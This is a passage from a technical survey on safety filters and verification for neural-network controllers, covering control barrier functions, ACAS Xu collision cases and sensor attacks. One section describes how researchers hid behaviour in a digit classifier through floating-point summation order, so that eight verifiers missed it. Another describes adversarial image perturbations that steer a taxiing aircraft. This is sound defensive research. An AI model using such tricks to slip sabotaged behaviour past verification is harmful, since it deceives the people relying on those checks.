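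One of their examples uses the cart's dynamics and the safe set p² + v² ≤ 1. At p = 1 and v = 0, the cart is at rest on the edge of the set. Near this point on the edge, the filter commands about −1 if the cart is moving outward very slowly and 0 if it is moving inward. The command jumps but stays bounded.

In their second example, the input's effect shrinks with v². At the edge of the set, the filter commands about −100 when v = 0.1 and about −10,000 when v = 0.01. Alyaseen and colleagues show that when the smallest safe command grows without limit like this, no bounded controller can be safe. They also show that the jump points on the boundary depend only on the safe set, so choosing a different h or α for the same set cannot remove them.

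A certificate that holds with a margin at every safe state, as Jiang and Clark require, avoids the problem. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) adds that, when commands are unlimited, such a margin makes the filter locally Lipschitz as well as continuous. Sampling also helps in one respect, because the plant's equations have only one solution while the command is constant, even if the filter's output jumps from one measurement to the next. But near a jump, a tiny measurement error can change the command a great deal.

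Kim adds that the quadratic program solver can introduce its own jumps, through numerical tolerances or switching between active constraints.

In Kim's crowd simulation, a filter cut the collision rate from 19.4% to 10.8%. Conflicting constraints and the interval between commands could both explain the remaining collisions. Kim does not measure how much each contributed, so it is unclear whether faster updates would have prevented many of these collisions.

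### A verified network on a real computer

A verifier usually proves a property of a network that computes with exact real numbers. The computer that runs the network rounds after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. In double precision, for example, (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ gives 0 because the numbers just above 2⁵³ are 2 apart, but (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 gives 1. The order depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs the computer processes at once, and on parallel hardware it can change from run to run.

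Researchers first focused on rounding inside the verifier. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) found cases in which this rounding made two verifiers give wrong results. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that even a verifier that correctly bounds the ideal network's output can miss an output that the deployed network produces.

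To demonstrate this, they added sums like the one above to a network that recognises handwritten digits, and wired them so that an unexpected result changed the network's answers. On a graphics processor, one altered network classified 98.11% of test images correctly when it processed them ten at a time, but only 0.11% when it processed them one at a time. They then tested eight verifiers, including β-CROWN, from the same family as alpha-beta-CROWN. Each verifier missed at least two kinds of hidden behaviour.

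These networks were image classifiers that the researchers had sabotaged. In an ordinary controller, the differences are usually much smaller, since even single precision keeps about seven significant digits. A certificate that holds with a margin can tolerate such differences if the engineer has a bound on them, but the cart's certificate holds only with exact equality on its boundary curve, so it can't tolerate any there. Sabotage matters more when a company buys a network from a supplier and relies on a verifier to check it.

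Szász and colleagues explain what a verifier would need to solve the problem, though they do not offer one. If the deployed computer always adds in the same known order, a verifier that follows the same order, precision and rounding rules can give valid bounds. The proof then depends on the computer and its software, so an update to a numerical library could invalidate a certificate even if the network is unchanged.

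### Verified advisories and mid-air collisions

A correct proof about a network may not apply to the system that uses it. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers compressed a large table of rules into 45 small neural networks, and once a second one of these networks advises either no turn or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Researchers have often used the networks to test verifiers. A typical property is that the network advises a turn if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Proving this property covers a single output, but doesn't show whether the turn comes early enough or what the networks will advise a few seconds later.

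Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks and the aircraft together. They assumed perfect sensors, aircraft that follow each advisory immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They defined a near mid-air collision as coming within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation. They divided all such states into about 1.27 million groups and worked backward from them, one second at a time, to check whether any flight starting outside the system's range could reach one. To keep the analysis manageable, they rounded the state to a grid before running the networks.

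The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the aircraft also collided from the same starting states when the original networks were used without rounding. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the system turned it back. In another, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder wrapped from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran think this jump in the network's input is a likely cause.

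Random simulation is a poor way to find such cases. It found about 17 collisions per 1.5 million encounters between aircraft at the same altitude, and about one per 21 million encounters when the altitude difference was changing. In 150 million same-altitude encounters, it found no collision in which the aircraft flew faster than 452 feet per second, while the backward search found one at 882.

Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe when the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but their analysis checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft meeting head-on at a combined speed of up to 2,400 feet per second could cross the 1,000-foot danger zone between checks. Ruling this out would require extending the proof to continuous time, which Bak and Tran describe as possible.

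Closed-loop proofs now cover networks that interpret camera images. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) reports that earlier work guarantees that an aircraft using such a network to taxi will stay on the runway from most starting points, provided nobody disturbs the images.

### When the measured state is wrong

A filter computes its constraint from an estimate of the state. If the cart's sensor overstates the distance to the wall by half a metre, the filter starts braking half a metre too late. If the estimate is never more than δ from the true state, then by the same argument as for sampling, q at the true state is at least q at the estimate minus Lδ. A margin of Lδ therefore restores the guarantee. If the filter also acts at intervals, the margin must be L(TΔ + δ).

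L has to cover changes in the input's effect, so this margin grows with the size of the command, as it does for an error in the input matrix. With a large δ, the filter may have no solution. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* avoids this by treating a wrong estimate as a wrong command, since the filter computes the command for a state the plant is not in. It subtracts γ₁‖b‖ + γ₂‖b‖² from the constraint, where the designer chooses the positive numbers γ₁ and γ₂. If the command is off by at most γ₁, the original safe set stays invariant. If it is off by a larger amount d, the plant stays in the set where

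h ≥ α⁻¹(−(d − γ₁)²/(4γ₂)).

With α(h) = h, γ₁ = 0.2, γ₂ = 1 and d = 0.6, h can fall to −0.04. If commands are unlimited, such a filter exists for every CBF that satisfies its inequality strictly. The designer can build the filter without knowing the size of the error, but must know it to tell which guarantee applies. The size of d also depends on how sharply the filter's command changes with the state, so a filter whose command jumps can turn a tiny estimation error into a large command error.

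*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) compares several filters in simulation. The proposed filter uses the worst drift over all possible states but evaluates the input's effect only at the estimate. After choosing a command, it can check whether the remaining error could break the inequality. A second version replaces the worst-case calculation with a neural network, so it is faster and less cautious but has no guarantee. The table shows results from 1,000 runs per filter for a quadrotor with twelve state variables, at the larger of two error levels.

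| Filter | Collisions | Runs that timed out |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBF | 17.7% | 0% |
| Robust CBF, γ₁ = γ₂ = 0.2 | 15.5% | 0% |
| Robust CBF, γ₁ = γ₂ = 1 | 3.8% | 0% |
| Command safe for every possible state | 0% | 2% |
| Worst-case drift | 0% | 0% |
| Learned version | 0% | 0% |

They also tested the learned version on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot that had to walk past two obstacles. The robot estimated its position from its own movements and underestimated the distance it had travelled by up to 18%. The researchers added a sideways error of 15 centimetres. The robot avoided collisions in 7 of 10 trials with an ordinary CBF and in all 10 with the learned version. Ten trials without a collision are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collision rate of up to 26%. The researchers had set the filter's error bound to cover both the drift and the added error, so the trials do not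 show what happens when the bound is too small.

### Sensor data under attack

Engineers usually derive δ from errors recorded in ordinary operation. An attacker who can alter the sensor data can choose errors that never appear in those records, keep them in the same direction, and apply them when the plant is near the boundary. The docking simulations by Wang and colleagues showed how much more harm deliberate perturbations can do than random ones.

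Neural networks can be very sensitive to small changes in an image. Suppose a network's position estimate can change by 100 metres per unit of change in pixel brightness. Altering each pixel by 0.02 could then move the estimate by 2 metres, even if its error on unaltered images never exceeds 0.3 metres.

GUARDIAN, a safety filter by Rober and colleagues, instead assumes that an attack changes each sensor value by at most ε, so the true image lies in a known box around the received one. At every step, a network verifier bounds the states that the network could output for any image in this box. Adding the network's ordinary error to these bounds gives a set that must contain the true state.

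The filter also needs a map of the recoverable states, from which some sequence of commands can keep the plant safe under the worst disturbances. The designer computes this map beforehand with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which usually works on a grid of states and so becomes impractical in high dimensions. If the proposed command leads to a recoverable state from every state in the uncertainty set, the filter allows it. Otherwise, the filter applies the command with the best worst-case result.

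The proof assumes known control-affine dynamics with bounded disturbances, a command that is a single number, and one direction of command that is safer for every possible state near the boundary. For example, steering right helps an aircraft near the left edge of a runway, whatever its exact position. This shared direction is why the true state can stay safe even when part of the uncertainty set lies off the runway. The set must also be small enough for one direction to work, and the system can check this only while it runs.

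In a simulated taxiing test, an attack with ε = 0.021 steered an unprotected aircraft off the runway. With GUARDIAN, the aircraft stayed on the runway, and each 0.1-second step took about 0.03 seconds to compute. All of the 100,000 other simulated paths consistent with the altered images also stayed on the runway. In a second test, a vehicle estimated its position from its distances to four landmarks. An ordinary reachability filter allowed violations under attack, but GUARDIAN prevented them in all the runs shown.

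The assumption of a common safe direction fails when an obstacle is straight ahead, because steering left may be safe for some possible states and unsafe for others. In the obstacle-avoidance tests by Rober, Jia and How, GUARDIAN had collisions, and in many runs the vehicle failed to reach its goal in time. The guarantee also no longer holds if the attacker can change the data by more than ε, for example by replacing the whole image. Computer arithmetic may also undermine the guarantee, because GUARDIAN relies on CROWN-style bounds while it runs, and Szász and colleagues proved that such bounds can miss outputs of the deployed network.
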